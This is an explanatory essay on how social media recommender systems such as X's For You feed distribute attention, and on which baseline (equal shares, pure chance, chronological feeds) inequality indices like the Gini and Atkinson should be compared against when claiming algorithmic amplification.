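# Defining algorithmic amplification on social media: which baseline should attention inequality be compared against?

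## How a social media feed distributes attention

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform puts together separately for each user. On most large platforms, a set of models and rules called a recommender system selects and orders the posts. Users have time for only a small part of what others publish, so the order of a feed also divides attention among authors. This division is very uneven, with a few authors getting most of the views. The recommender system may be to blame, as critics often say, but audiences also concentrate on the same few authors without one, through shared tastes, imitation and following.

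In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three designs for social media feeds. In the subscription design, users see posts from the accounts they follow. The network design adds resharing, which can spread a post well beyond the author's own followers. In the algorithmic design, the platform shows each user the posts it predicts they will engage with, and whom they follow matters little or not at all. Real platforms mix these designs. Twitter, now X, kept almost entirely to the network design until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's For You page comes closest to the algorithmic design.

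The follow graph records which accounts follow which. For each user, it divides posts into in-network posts, from accounts the user follows, and out-of-network posts, from all other accounts. A reverse-chronological feed shows in-network posts, newest first, so it needs only the follow graph and the time of each post.

### One post, from publication to screen

X is the only major network to publish parts of its recommender system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so its For You feed is a convenient example. The documentation has gaps. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code X released in January 2026 was "redacted". In August 2026, X released far more, including its filters and the numerical weights behind the ranking, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering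 Algorithms*, which relayed TechCrunch's report.

Suppose a baker with 800 followers posts a photograph of a loaf on X. X assembles a reader's For You feed only when the reader opens the app. Scoring every recent post for every reader would take far too much computation, so X first uses a less demanding method to pick candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in its code documentation. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the reader follows. Phoenix searches the rest of the platform, representing readers and posts as lists of numbers and returning the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. The baker's post can therefore easily become a candidate for the 800 followers, but it must compete with posts from across the platform to become one for anybody else. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen,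 and those from accounts the reader has blocked or muted. Only the remaining posts are scored, so a post that drops out earlier cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

Next comes the scoring. For each remaining candidate, Phoenix estimates how likely this particular reader is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, block its author, report it, and so on. There are about sixty such predictions by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code. A weighted sum turns them into one number:

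score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The weights below come from the August release, as reported in Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The probabilities are invented for one reader looking at the loaf.

| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 |
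| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0002 | −0.0086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 |

These five terms add up to about 0.049. The positive rows contribute equally, although the reader is forty times likelier to like the loaf than to copy its link, because X gives rare actions larger weights. Reports are especially rare, and Antipov notes that one is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. The formula uses predictions of what one reader will do, not counts of likes or reports, so some readers of the code were wrong in August when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

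X also changes these weights often. According to Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72 (thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

Hand-written rules, which engineers call business logic, then adjust the score. JOPR lists the ones in the August code:

- X multiplied the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75, which takes the loaf from 0.049 to 0.037 for a reader who does not follow the baker.
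- A second post by the same author in the same feed kept 62.5% of its score, a third kept 43.75%, and the penalty bottomed out at 25%.
- For original posts between people who follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rose from 5 to 20.
- One post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, could get a lift to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The baker would qualify.

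The overall effect of these rules on inequality is hard to determine. The discount on out-of-network posts favors authors who already have followers, while the lift favors authors who don't. The penalty on repeated authors stops one account from filling a reader's feed, but the same account can still appear once in each of ten million feeds, which is enough to concentrate attention heavily. Much of the system's behavior also depends on the trained model and can't be determined by reading the code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes this point about the January release, noting that earlier versions showed an explicit preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas the current model learns from likes, replies and reposts what tends to attract attention.

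After the adjustments, X keeps the top 50 posts and shows 35 of them. The extra posts replace any that a final visibility check removes for reasons such as spam or violence. The check is stricter when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so a label on the baker's loaf post could remove it from strangers' feeds while followers still see it.

### Impressions, reach and engagement

A platform counts an impression each time a post stays on a user's screen for a set time. Reach is the number of different users who saw the post. Engagement is any action a user takes on it, such as a like, reply, click or repost. If 300 people see a post, 60 of them twice, and three like it, the post has 360 impressions, a reach of 300 and three engagements. Engagement rates this low are normal. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5%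 on TikTok.

The measures of attention can rank authors differently. Someone who argues all day with the same forty people may get many replies but very little reach. A finding that attention is unequal by one measure therefore may not hold for the others.

The system then adds the responses to the reader's history, which the model uses to make its next predictions, and engineers use them as examples when they retrain the model. Narayanan calls this behavioral record the fuel of the recommendation engine. By the essay's estimate, a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The photograph of the loaf also builds up a record of who engaged with it. Platforms treat two posts as similar when similar people engaged with them, so the first readers' reactions help determine who sees the photograph next. If one of those readers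 follows the baker, the follow graph changes, and the baker's later posts are in-network for that reader.

This loop makes it hard to assign causes, because the predictions are based on what readers did, which depended partly on what the platform had shown them.

### Other components that steer attention

The main feed is only one of the places where a reader might come across the baker. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe the others in another 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Account suggestions propose people to follow (X shows a panel of them at the sixth position in the For You feed). Search ranks both posts and accounts. Trending and "Explore" pages show popular posts, usually chosen to match the reader's inferred interests. Moderation models score posts for toxicity or spam, and platforms can use those scores to remove a post or rank it lower.

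Small changes in ranking can have large effects where posts spread by resharing. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the probability that a user would see it in the feed. A 10% cut barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because the chain of resharing died out near the author. The exact numbers are specific to that simulation, but they show why the size of a change in ranking doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect.

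All of these parts affect whom people follow, and the follow graph feeds the main ranking. Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system. That is reasonable, but it makes measurement harder, since an experimenter who can usually switch off one ranking model can hardly switch off the whole system.

### Unequal attention and algorithm-caused inequality

People easily confuse the claim that attention is unequal with the claim that the recommender system made it more unequal than it would otherwise have been.

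The first claim is well supported, and was true before ranked feeds. In a Twitter study that Narayanan cites, Goel, Anderson, Hofman and Watts found that fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets got 1,000 retweets. Their data come from before 2016, and Twitter had no ranked feed then.

Evidence for the second is thinner. Narayanan suspects that inequality grows with the algorithm's role in spreading content, and cites figures from two platforms. The most popular fifth of a TikTok account's videos bring in 76% of its views, and its biggest hit is on average 64 times as popular as its median video. On YouTube, where subscriptions matter more, the figures are 73% and 40 times. These figures support the suspicion only loosely, because they describe inequality among one account's videos, not among authors, and because the two platforms differ in much besides their recommender systems, including video length.

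Attention can be unequal even when a recommender system has reduced the inequality. In a small example, ten authors post once each, and 100 readers read everything in their feeds. One author is a footballer with 90 followers, and the other nine authors have 10 followers each. A reverse-chronological feed produces 180 impressions, of which the footballer gets 90, or half. A recommender system then replaces 27 of the footballer's impressions with out-of-network posts by the other nine authors, giving each of them three extra impressions. The footballer now gets 63 impressions and each of the others gets 13. The footballer's share has fallen from 50% to 35%, but it is still much larger than any other author's.

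Suppose instead that all ten authors had 18 followers. The reverse-chronological feed would have given each author 10% of the impressions, and a recommender system that produced the same 63 and 13 would have caused all of the inequality. Somebody who sees only the final counts cannot tell the two cases apart, so anyone who says that a platform concentrates attention on a few authors has to specify which baseline they are comparing against. The follow graph is itself a questionable baseline, since earlier recommendations helped to build it.

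Whether the ranking or readers cause attention to concentrate matters for creators' incomes. Lum and Lazovich worry that uneven amplification could direct social media earnings to groups that are already privileged, and Narayanan points out that a ranking change that devalues one type of content could wipe out a creator's livelihood at any time. If the ranking causes the concentration, a platform may be able to spread earnings more widely by changing it. If readers cause the concentration, the same change might show people posts they want less, and creators' incomes would then depend on whether readers tolerate those posts.

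*X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes research on nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the For You feed appeared to shift opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after users returned to the chronological feed. This is a good reason to care which authors a feed favors, but it isn't evidence that the feed made attention more concentrated, because a ranking can replace one dominant author with another and leave the distribution just as unequal.

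A law that regulates amplification has to compare it against some baseline, even if only by implication. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski introduced in 2021, would have made companies liable when their algorithms amplify misinformation that leads to offline violence. The bill covered services that use an algorithm to rank or recommend information, but exempted feeds in reverse-chronological order, feeds in order of overall popularity, and content that a user deliberately looks for. Lum and Lazovich read those exemptions as a clue to what the drafters considered neutral. The popularity exemption is odd if the concern is concentration of attention, because a feed in order of overall popularity shows everyone the same few posts and could easily leave attention more unequal than a personalized ranking would.

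## What inequality indices measure

An inequality index turns a distribution of attention into one number. Economists devised the best-known indices for income and wealth, and researchers later applied them to followers, likes and impressions. For the footballer with 63 impressions and the nine other authors with 13 each, the Gini index is 0.25, whatever caused the gap. An index can be high for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as many authors having very few readers.

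### Four measures and five authors

Take five authors with 0, 4, 16, 36 and 144 impressions, which makes 200 in all and an average of 40.

A Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz introduced in 1905, plots the cumulative share of impressions against the cumulative share of authors, ranked from least seen to most seen. Here the bottom 20% of authors have none of the impressions, the bottom 40% have 2%, the bottom 60% 10%, and the bottom 80% 28%. If every author had 40 impressions, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The curve falls further below that diagonal as the distribution becomes more unequal.

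The Gini index, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912, is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under this curve is 0.18, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64. An equivalent formula uses the gaps between authors. For n authors with counts x₁ to xₙ and an average of μ:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

If we pick two of the five authors at random, allowing repeats, their counts differ by 51.2 on average. Dividing 51.2 by twice the mean again gives 0.64. The index is 0 when all counts are equal and 1 − 1/n when one of n authors has everything, which is 0.8 for five authors and practically 1 for a million.

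The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed an index with an adjustable parameter, ε, for how much one minds inequality:

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 0 the index is always 0, and larger values put more weight on the authors who have least. With ε = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the counts (the roots are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12) to get 4.8, then squares that to get 23.04. Dividing by the mean count of 40 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.424. If the benefit of attention grows with its square root, about 23 impressions for each author would do as much good as the actual distribution, which averages 40. At ε = 1 the formula uses the geometric mean, and a single author with no impressions makes the index 1. Values of 1 or more are therefore useless for social media, where many authors have no impressions.

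The top 1% share is the percentage of all impressions that go to the most-seen 1% of authors. Five authors are too few to have a top 1%, but their top 20% is the author with 144 impressions, whose share is 72%. In real data, authors can tie at the cutoff, so the measure needs a rule for ties. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a study of Twitter data, counts everyone at or above the 99th percentile, so a tie there can include more than 1% of authors.

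Inequality indices differ in how much weight they give to particular changes. For example, the author with the most impressions could lose four of them to either the author with none or the author with 36.

| Impressions | Gini | Atkinson (ε = 0.5) | Top author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 16, 36, 144 | 0.640 | 0.424 | 72% |
| 4, 4, 16, 36, 140 | 0.608 | 0.333 | 70% |
| 0, 4, 16, 40, 140 | 0.632 | 0.416 | 70% |

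The gift to the author with none lowers the Gini index four times as much as the gift to the runner-up, and the Atkinson index about twelve times as much. The top share falls by two points either way, because it depends only on what the top group has.

### Anonymity

Criminologists have worked on much the same mathematics, because a few streets account for most of a city's crime. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, recommend the Gini index for measuring this concentration and list four properties in its favor. The index doesn't depend on the overall level of the counts (multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged), the number of units, or which unit has which count, a property called anonymity. It also falls when part of a larger count is transferred to a smaller one.

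If the author with 144 impressions and the author with none swap impression counts, the Lorenz curve and all three indices stay the same. This property suits income statistics, since a country doesn't become more equal when a different family gets rich. But it is a serious limitation when measuring amplification, because any index of this kind would stay the same if a ranking change gave the audience of one party's most popular accounts to the other party's.

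Anonymity also makes the length of the measurement period important. If the five authors rotate so that each occupies every position once over five days, the Gini index is 0.64 every day. Over the whole period, each author gets 200 impressions and the index is 0. Daily figures can therefore be identical on a platform where a different unknown author goes viral each day and on one where the same celebrity always gets the most impressions.

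### Twitter in August 2021

In a study from inside Twitter, *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) collected the responses to posts that more than 100 million authors made in August 2021. They included anyone who had posted that month, had at least one follower, and had at least one Tweet that Twitter selected for display on a timeline. Authors who met these conditions but received no likes, for example, stayed in the data for likes with a count of zero. The team counted impressions, profile clicks, likes, Retweets, replies and quote Tweets (Retweets with a comment added). An impression required at least half of the Tweet to be visible for at least half a second.

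For all six, the Gini index was above 0.95 and the top 1% share was above 70%. Profile clicks were the least concentrated and quote Tweets the most. Lazovich (2022), summarizing the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that the top 1% of users received almost 80% of impressions and almost 90% of quote Tweets. If the other 99% had shared the remaining fifth of impressions equally, the Gini index would have been only about 0.79, so impressions must have been very unequal within that group too.

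*Attention Inequality in Social Media* (Zhu and Lerman, 2016) analyzed an earlier sample of Twitter users, in which the top 1% of users had about 50% of the retweets, 60% of the followers and 66% of the mentions. These figures are lower than the 2021 ones, but the samples differ too much to establish a trend.

Lazovich and colleagues then divided impressions by how each Tweet had reached the timeline. Impressions were most evenly distributed for in-network Tweets. Out-of-network Tweets appeared because an account the reader followed had liked them, because the follow graph suggested shared interests, or for various other reasons, such as a recent search. Impressions in this last group were the most concentrated. They found that the top 1% got about 77% of in-network impressions and nearly 99% of those from some out-of-network sources.

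According to the paper, in-network impressions can come only from followers, so they should grow roughly in proportion to an author's follower count. But when a follower likes a Tweet, Twitter may show it to that person's own followers. Each additional follower can therefore expose the Tweet to many more readers, so out-of-network impressions can grow faster than the follower count.

Lazovich and colleagues grouped authors by number of followers and compared in-network impressions with the miscellaneous out-of-network ones. Average impressions rose with followers at a similar rate for both. But among authors with few followers, out-of-network impressions were much more unequal than in-network ones, whereas among authors with very many followers the two Gini indices were nearly identical. They see some support here for the idea that only a small fraction of authors with few followers get a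 chance at out-of-network exposure. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because authors generally got fewer impressions from out-of-network suggestions, and low counts raise a Gini index even when authors' impressions differ only by luck.

These indices don't show that out-of-network suggestions made Twitter more unequal overall. Suppose the five authors' 200 impressions are all in-network, with a Gini index of 0.64. An out-of-network source then adds 50 impressions and gives them all to the author who had none. The source's own index is 0.8, the highest possible for five authors, but the combined counts are 4, 16, 36, 50 and 144, and their index falls to about 0.50. On Twitter, the out-of-network impressions probably did widen the gaps, because the more unequal sources favored authors who had more followers on average. But that conclusion depends on knowing which authors benefited,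 and an anonymous index doesn't include that information.

Lazovich and colleagues do not determine how much of the inequality comes from the algorithm and how much from the network. They note that biases in earlier parts of the system may also contribute, and they leave separating the algorithm's effect from the network's to future work, as does Lazovich's June 2022 summary. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by simulating several feed designs on three artificial networks. A feed that ordered posts by quality and another that auctioned places gave the most unequal attention when all users were equally well positioned, but the least unequal when a few users had most of the connections. The ranking of these designs by the inequality they cause therefore depends on the network.

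The Twitter team also wanted to know which measures engineers could use routinely, so it scored seven of them on eight criteria. The table shows the main ones.

| Criterion | Gini | Atkinson | Top X% share | 80/20 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning at any population size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable to different parts of the distribution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged if all counts grow by the same factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
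| Computable from subgroups | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Translates into numbers of users | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Stability | High | High | High | Low |
| Spread between different distributions | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

Top shares scored best, failing only the criterion on subgroups. The ratios, which compare the top 20% with the bottom 20%, could be calculated only for impressions, because the bottom 20% of authors had received no likes, replies or other engagement, which made the denominator zero.

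The "yes" for the Gini index on the subgroup criterion is doubtful. Lazovich and colleagues describe the total index as the population-weighted average of the subgroups' indices. But if the footballer is one group and the nine authors with 13 impressions each are another, both groups have an index of 0, while all ten people together have an index of 0.25. A correct formula needs a term for the gap between the groups. The list of criteria also omits the requirement that a transfer from a larger author to a smaller one lower the index, which the top share doesn't meet. If the author with 36 impressions gave half of them to the author with none, the top author's share would still be 72%. An engineer who watched only the top 1% share could easily miss rising inequality among the other 99%.

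### Equal shares as a baseline

All these indices measure how far a distribution is from one in which everyone has the same amount. Anyone who quotes a Gini index of 0.95 without a comparison is therefore using equal shares as the baseline, perhaps unintentionally. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) treats the Gini index as the deviation of exposure from an equal distribution. Rampisela adds that researchers often don't know which recommendations would produce the fairest score on a measure. For some measures, no set of recommendations can achieve the ideal score.

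There is a reasonable case for more equal attention. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute starts from the principle that an additional view matters more to a producer with ten views than to one with 10 million. The researchers build this principle into a recommender system's objective, using functions closely related to the Gini index. The objective balances a more even distribution of exposure against the quality of the ranking for users, so it doesn't aim for complete equality.

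Complete equality would have serious drawbacks. In the first footballer example, each account would get 18 of the 180 impressions, so the footballer would lose 72 of 90, all of them views by people who had chosen to follow the account. The platform would also have to find readers for every spam account that met the threshold for inclusion.

Some authors also publish far more than others. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that the most active 10% of the accounts its participants followed published more than half of those accounts' tweets. The Gini index was 0.72 for tweets published and 0.83 for the tweets from those accounts that participants saw, though both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of 0.56 to 0.87 and 0.59 to 0.99. A baseline of equal shares therefore gives an inequality of 0.83, while a baseline of what the accounts posted gives an excess of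 0.11. Treating posts equally is also different from treating authors equally, because a feed that gave every post the same number of impressions would still give more to prolific authors.

More attention isn't always a benefit, either. Lazovich and colleagues caution that their measures work best where a less skewed distribution is clearly an improvement. People use Quote Tweets to mock as well as to recommend, so spreading them more equally isn't clearly better.

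Equal shares are therefore a poor target for a whole platform. They are easier to defend for authors who post about equally often, in the same language and on the same subject, because a large gap between such authors needs explaining.

### Pure chance as a baseline

Even a system that treated all authors identically wouldn't produce equal shares. Suppose that a lottery decides which author gets each impression, and that every author has the same chance in every draw. Some authors will be lucky. With many authors and an average of m impressions per author, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. Its Gini index, which appears in Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, is

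G = exp(−2m) × [I₀(2m) + I₁(2m)]

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, available in most statistical software. The same value comes from a sum that needs no special functions. Let F(k) be the share of authors with k impressions or fewer. Then G is the sum of F(k) × [1 − F(k)] over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, divided by m. For m = 1, F(k) runs 0.368, 0.736, 0.920, 0.981 and onward, and the products add up to 0.233 + 0.194 + 0.074 + 0.019 + 0.004 = 0.524, with only tiny terms to follow.

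The table gives the results of this lottery for several averages.

| Mean impressions per author | Authors with none | Gini | Gini without those authors | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.9% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.3% |

If impressions are distributed purely at random, with an average of one each, their Gini index is higher than that of US income, which Zhu and Lerman put below 0.5. With an average of a tenth of an impression each, the index rises to 0.91.

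Criminologists ran into this problem because serious crimes are rare. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, simulated populations in which everyone had the same risk of being a victim. The Gini index and the share of crimes suffered by the top 10% still rose as the crime rate fell. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, built a chance baseline by randomly assigning recorded crimes in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia to street segments, then compared it with the actual map. Most types of crime were still concentrated, but less so than earlier studies had reported, sometimes considerably.

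Bernasco and Steenbeek instead measure the distance from the most equal distribution that the number of events allows. If there are five crimes and ten places, at least five places must have none, so the Gini index can't be lower than 0.5. This adjustment is smaller than the lottery's. With half an impression per author, the most equal distribution has an index of 0.5, while a lottery among many authors gives about 0.67.

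Chance can't explain the Twitter figures. A lottery produces a Gini index of 0.95 only if the average is about 0.05 engagements per author, and it gives the top 1% of authors a 70% share only if the average is about 0.014. With 100 million authors, an average of 0.014 would mean about 1.4 million engagements in the month. Twitter's users surely produced far more than that, even counting only quote Tweets.

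Chance may explain some of the differences between types of engagement, however. If every impression had the same small probability of leading to a quote Tweet, quote Tweets would still be more concentrated than impressions, because luck matters more when events are rarer. Profile clicks must also be much rarer than impressions, yet they were less concentrated, presumably because people look up authors they don't already know.

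The lottery probably understates how much luck there is on social media. It assigns impressions one at a time, whereas real ones arrive in bunches, such as when a popular account reshares a post. Suppose impressions come in batches of 100 and authors receive an average of one batch each. The mean is 100 impressions per author, for which the table gives an index of 0.06 if impressions are assigned one at a time. With batches, chance determines how many batches each author gets, and the index is 0.52.

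### Authors with no attention

The number of authors with a count of zero affects the Gini index in a simple way. If z is the share of authors with no attention, and G+ is the index among the rest, then

G = z + (1 − z) × G+

In the five-author example, z is 0.2 and the index among the other four is 0.55, so the full index is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64. If G+ is 0.8, the full index is 0.9 when half of all authors get no attention and 0.98 when nine in ten get none, even though inequality among the remaining authors is the same in both cases.

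Inequality indices depend heavily on which accounts count as authors. Lazovich and colleagues left out accounts with no followers and accounts whose Tweets Twitter never selected for a timeline. Including another 100 million accounts with no impressions would have doubled the population and raised an index of 0.95 to 0.975. The top 1% share would also have risen, because the top 1% would have contained twice as many accounts. Two studies of the same platform in the same month can therefore disagree just because they include different accounts.

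Prieto Curiel compares leaving out everyone with a count of zero to claiming that South Africa has achieved income equality by considering only the richest 10% of the country. The objection is even stronger for a recommender system, because an author it never shows to anyone is one of its results. Chalfin and colleagues add that the omission reduces the distortion from rare events but doesn't remove it. Under pure chance, the formula in *On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions* (2025) still gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 among authors with at least one impression when the average is one impression per author. At an average of 0.1 it is only 0.05, because nearly everyone who has any impressions has exactly one.

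Omitting the zeros can even make a fall in inequality look like a rise. Suppose a platform takes one impression from the author with 144 and gives it to the author with none. This transfer can only make the distribution more equal, and the full Gini index falls from 0.640 to 0.632. The index without zeros rises from 0.55 to 0.632, because it covers four authors before the change and five after it.

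### Little room near 1

The formula also shows why a Gini index close to 1 hardly changes. When 90% of authors have no attention, the index can only vary between 0.9 and 1, however attention is distributed among the rest. If G+ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is a large change among authors who have an audience, the full index only rises from 0.95 to 0.98. *A measure of the concentration of rare events* reports the same problem with burglaries in the Netherlands, where the Gini index of the raw counts barely responded to changes in the distribution. With 100 million authors, sampling error is tiny, so researchers can detect a change of 0.001, but they can't tell from its size whether it matters.

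In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) used logarithms to give the Gini index more room to vary. For each user on X, YouTube and Gab, a platform with looser moderation, they took the median number of likes or comments per post in each five-day window, added 1, and took the logarithm. They then calculated the Gini index of the results. Applying the same transformation to the five authors' impressions lowers the index from 0.64 to 0.37.

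The logarithmic transformation makes the index depend on the overall level of activity. If all five authors had ten times as many impressions, the ordinary Gini index would still be 0.64, but the logarithmic one would fall from 0.37 to 0.30. A platform whose traffic was growing could seem to become more equal even though nobody's share had changed. The transformation also doesn't help with zeros, since the logarithm of 0 + 1 is 0. Many of the values that Pecile and colleagues found were still close to 1, probably because the typical post of most users received nothing.

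They also found that the index was highly stable over time and similar across datasets from the same platform. They conclude that the inequality is structural and not an incidental byproduct of algorithms, content or user preferences. The data can't support that conclusion, because the study didn't compare the same users with and without a recommender system, and an index near its ceiling would look stable in any case. Elsewhere, they name recommender systems as one possible reason why datasets from the same platform resemble each other.

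A simpler way to avoid the ceiling is to report z and G+ separately. In the earlier example, readers would see that 90% of authors got nothing and that the index among the rest had risen from 0.5 to 0.8, which they would recognize as a large change.

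## Amplification as a comparison between two distributions

A claim of amplification compares the distribution of attention that authors received with the distribution they would have received under some alternative, whereas a Gini index describes only one distribution. People who talk about amplification often don't specify the alternative, and some use the word for things that need no comparison.

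### Three meanings of the word

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, reviewed proposed definitions and asked people what they meant by the term. They found three common ideas:

- Counterfactual: the post reached more people than it would have reached on a platform with a different design.
- Distribution: the platform showed the post to people.
- Lack of agency: the platform showed people a post they hadn't asked for, or gave them no way to tell why they were seeing it.

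Whether a platform amplified a post, and to how many people, can depend on which of these three senses is meant. Suppose the baker with 800 followers posts another loaf. A reverse-chronological feed would have shown it to 500 of the followers, but a ranked feed shows it to 300 of them and to 100 strangers. In the counterfactual sense, the platform cut the post's reach by 20%, from 500 to 400. In the distribution sense, it amplified the post to 400 people. In the agency sense, it amplified the post to the 100 strangers, or perhaps to all 400 readers, since none of them can see why the ranking chose it.

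A feed has limited room, so showing any post means not showing another. Stray and colleagues therefore find it hard to see how amplification in the distribution sense would differ from display or ordinary editorial choice. But this sense does suit overtly harmful posts. Lum and Lazovich suggest counting the impressions of such posts, with no baseline, because any exposure is unwelcome. They would call this "algorithmic exposure" instead of amplification.

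In *Lecture II*, a philosophy lecture on how platforms distribute attention, Lazar (2024) points out that even a noticeboard outside a village store amplifies the people who pin notices to it. Lazar therefore sets aside the audience that a platform gathers just by existing, and proposes a scale for what the platform does beyond that. A post scores zero if it is on nobody's shortlist of candidates, and one if it is at the top of everybody's. This scale is useful for describing distribution, but its zero point is still a baseline, in which the platform recommends the post to nobody. A post at the top of every feed would score one even if every rival algorithm would have put it there too.

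Lack of agency is a reasonable complaint but hard to measure, because many people use recommender systems to find things they didn't know to ask for. *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* (Wisniak and Belli, 2024) proposes that platforms report how much of a creator's exposure comes from followers and how much from other users. For the loaf, a quarter came from other users. This measure is easy to calculate, but it assumes that people who don't follow the baker didn't want to see bread.

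Of the three senses, only the counterfactual one helps determine whether a recommender system concentrates attention, because only it compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

### Where the counterfactual definition comes from

Dean Eckles, who studies causal inference at MIT, testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee in December 2021. The written statement, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (Eckles, 2021), describes algorithmic amplification as "what content is given greater reach than it would have with some baseline algorithm". Lum and Lazovich credit their working definition to this testimony, but they specify a "neutral" baseline.

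Adding the word "neutral" makes the definition much harder to satisfy. Eckles had told the senators that even sorting posts by time is an algorithm, that there often isn't one obvious simple baseline, and that TikTok and YouTube have no obvious default ranking at all. Under the original wording, anyone can measure amplification by naming a baseline, but the revised wording also requires them to show that the baseline is neutral. Lum and Lazovich argue that the usual baseline is not neutral.

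Eckles also warned against naive versions of the definition, such as comparing how two algorithms would order the same posts for one account at one moment. This comparison shows which posts each algorithm ranks higher, but not what would happen if millions of people used the alternative algorithm for a year.

### Five requirements for a measure

A year after their first article, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) proposed a stricter definition in *Making Amplification Measurable*. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant". They require a measure to specify the content, baseline, outcome and time horizon, and to separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of user behavior.

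Researchers have to say which content they are measuring and how they identified it. This is difficult for categories such as "fake news", where the amount depends on the definition. It is easier when the content is everything a given author posts, but researchers still have to decide how to count reposts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) left out plain retweets by legislators because several legislators could retweet the same post, which made it unclear whom to credit.

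Stray and colleagues mention reverse-chronological feeds, random feeds and earlier versions of the same recommender system as possible baselines. They think that no baseline is universally correct and that comparing more than two algorithms is probably more useful. Eckles's testimony describes an experiment with a non-chronological baseline. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook randomly assigned more than a million Americans to a feed that ranked hard news higher, and compared them with users of its normal ranking.

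Several studies that report amplification don't compare two algorithms at all:

- *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. The same algorithm served all of them, so the result shows how much a reader's politics changes the feed. If X had pushed one celebrity equally hard on everyone, that celebrity's amplification would have been zero.
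- *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) compared tweets with others that had similar engagement and came from authors with similar follower counts. But tweets get more engagement when more people see them, so matching on engagement may remove some of the amplification that the study was looking for.
- *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) assumed that impressions grow in proportion to followers and to tweets. An author with twice the followers who tweets three times as often should then get six times the impressions.
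- *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studied fans who add a song to their playlists to get it recommended. Its measure of amplification is the song's gain in recommendations divided by the share of playlists that the fans altered. A value of 1 means that the song gained only in proportion to its new place in the training data.

None of these is a mistake, but their percentages can't sensibly go into one table.

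**Outcome.** Researchers have to choose between impressions and engagement. Stray and colleagues prefer impressions, for reasons that deserve a closer look below.

Holding behavior constant has to mean that users keep the same tendencies, so that a given person would respond to a given post in the same way under either algorithm. Their actions can still differ between the two algorithms, because nobody can like a post they never see.

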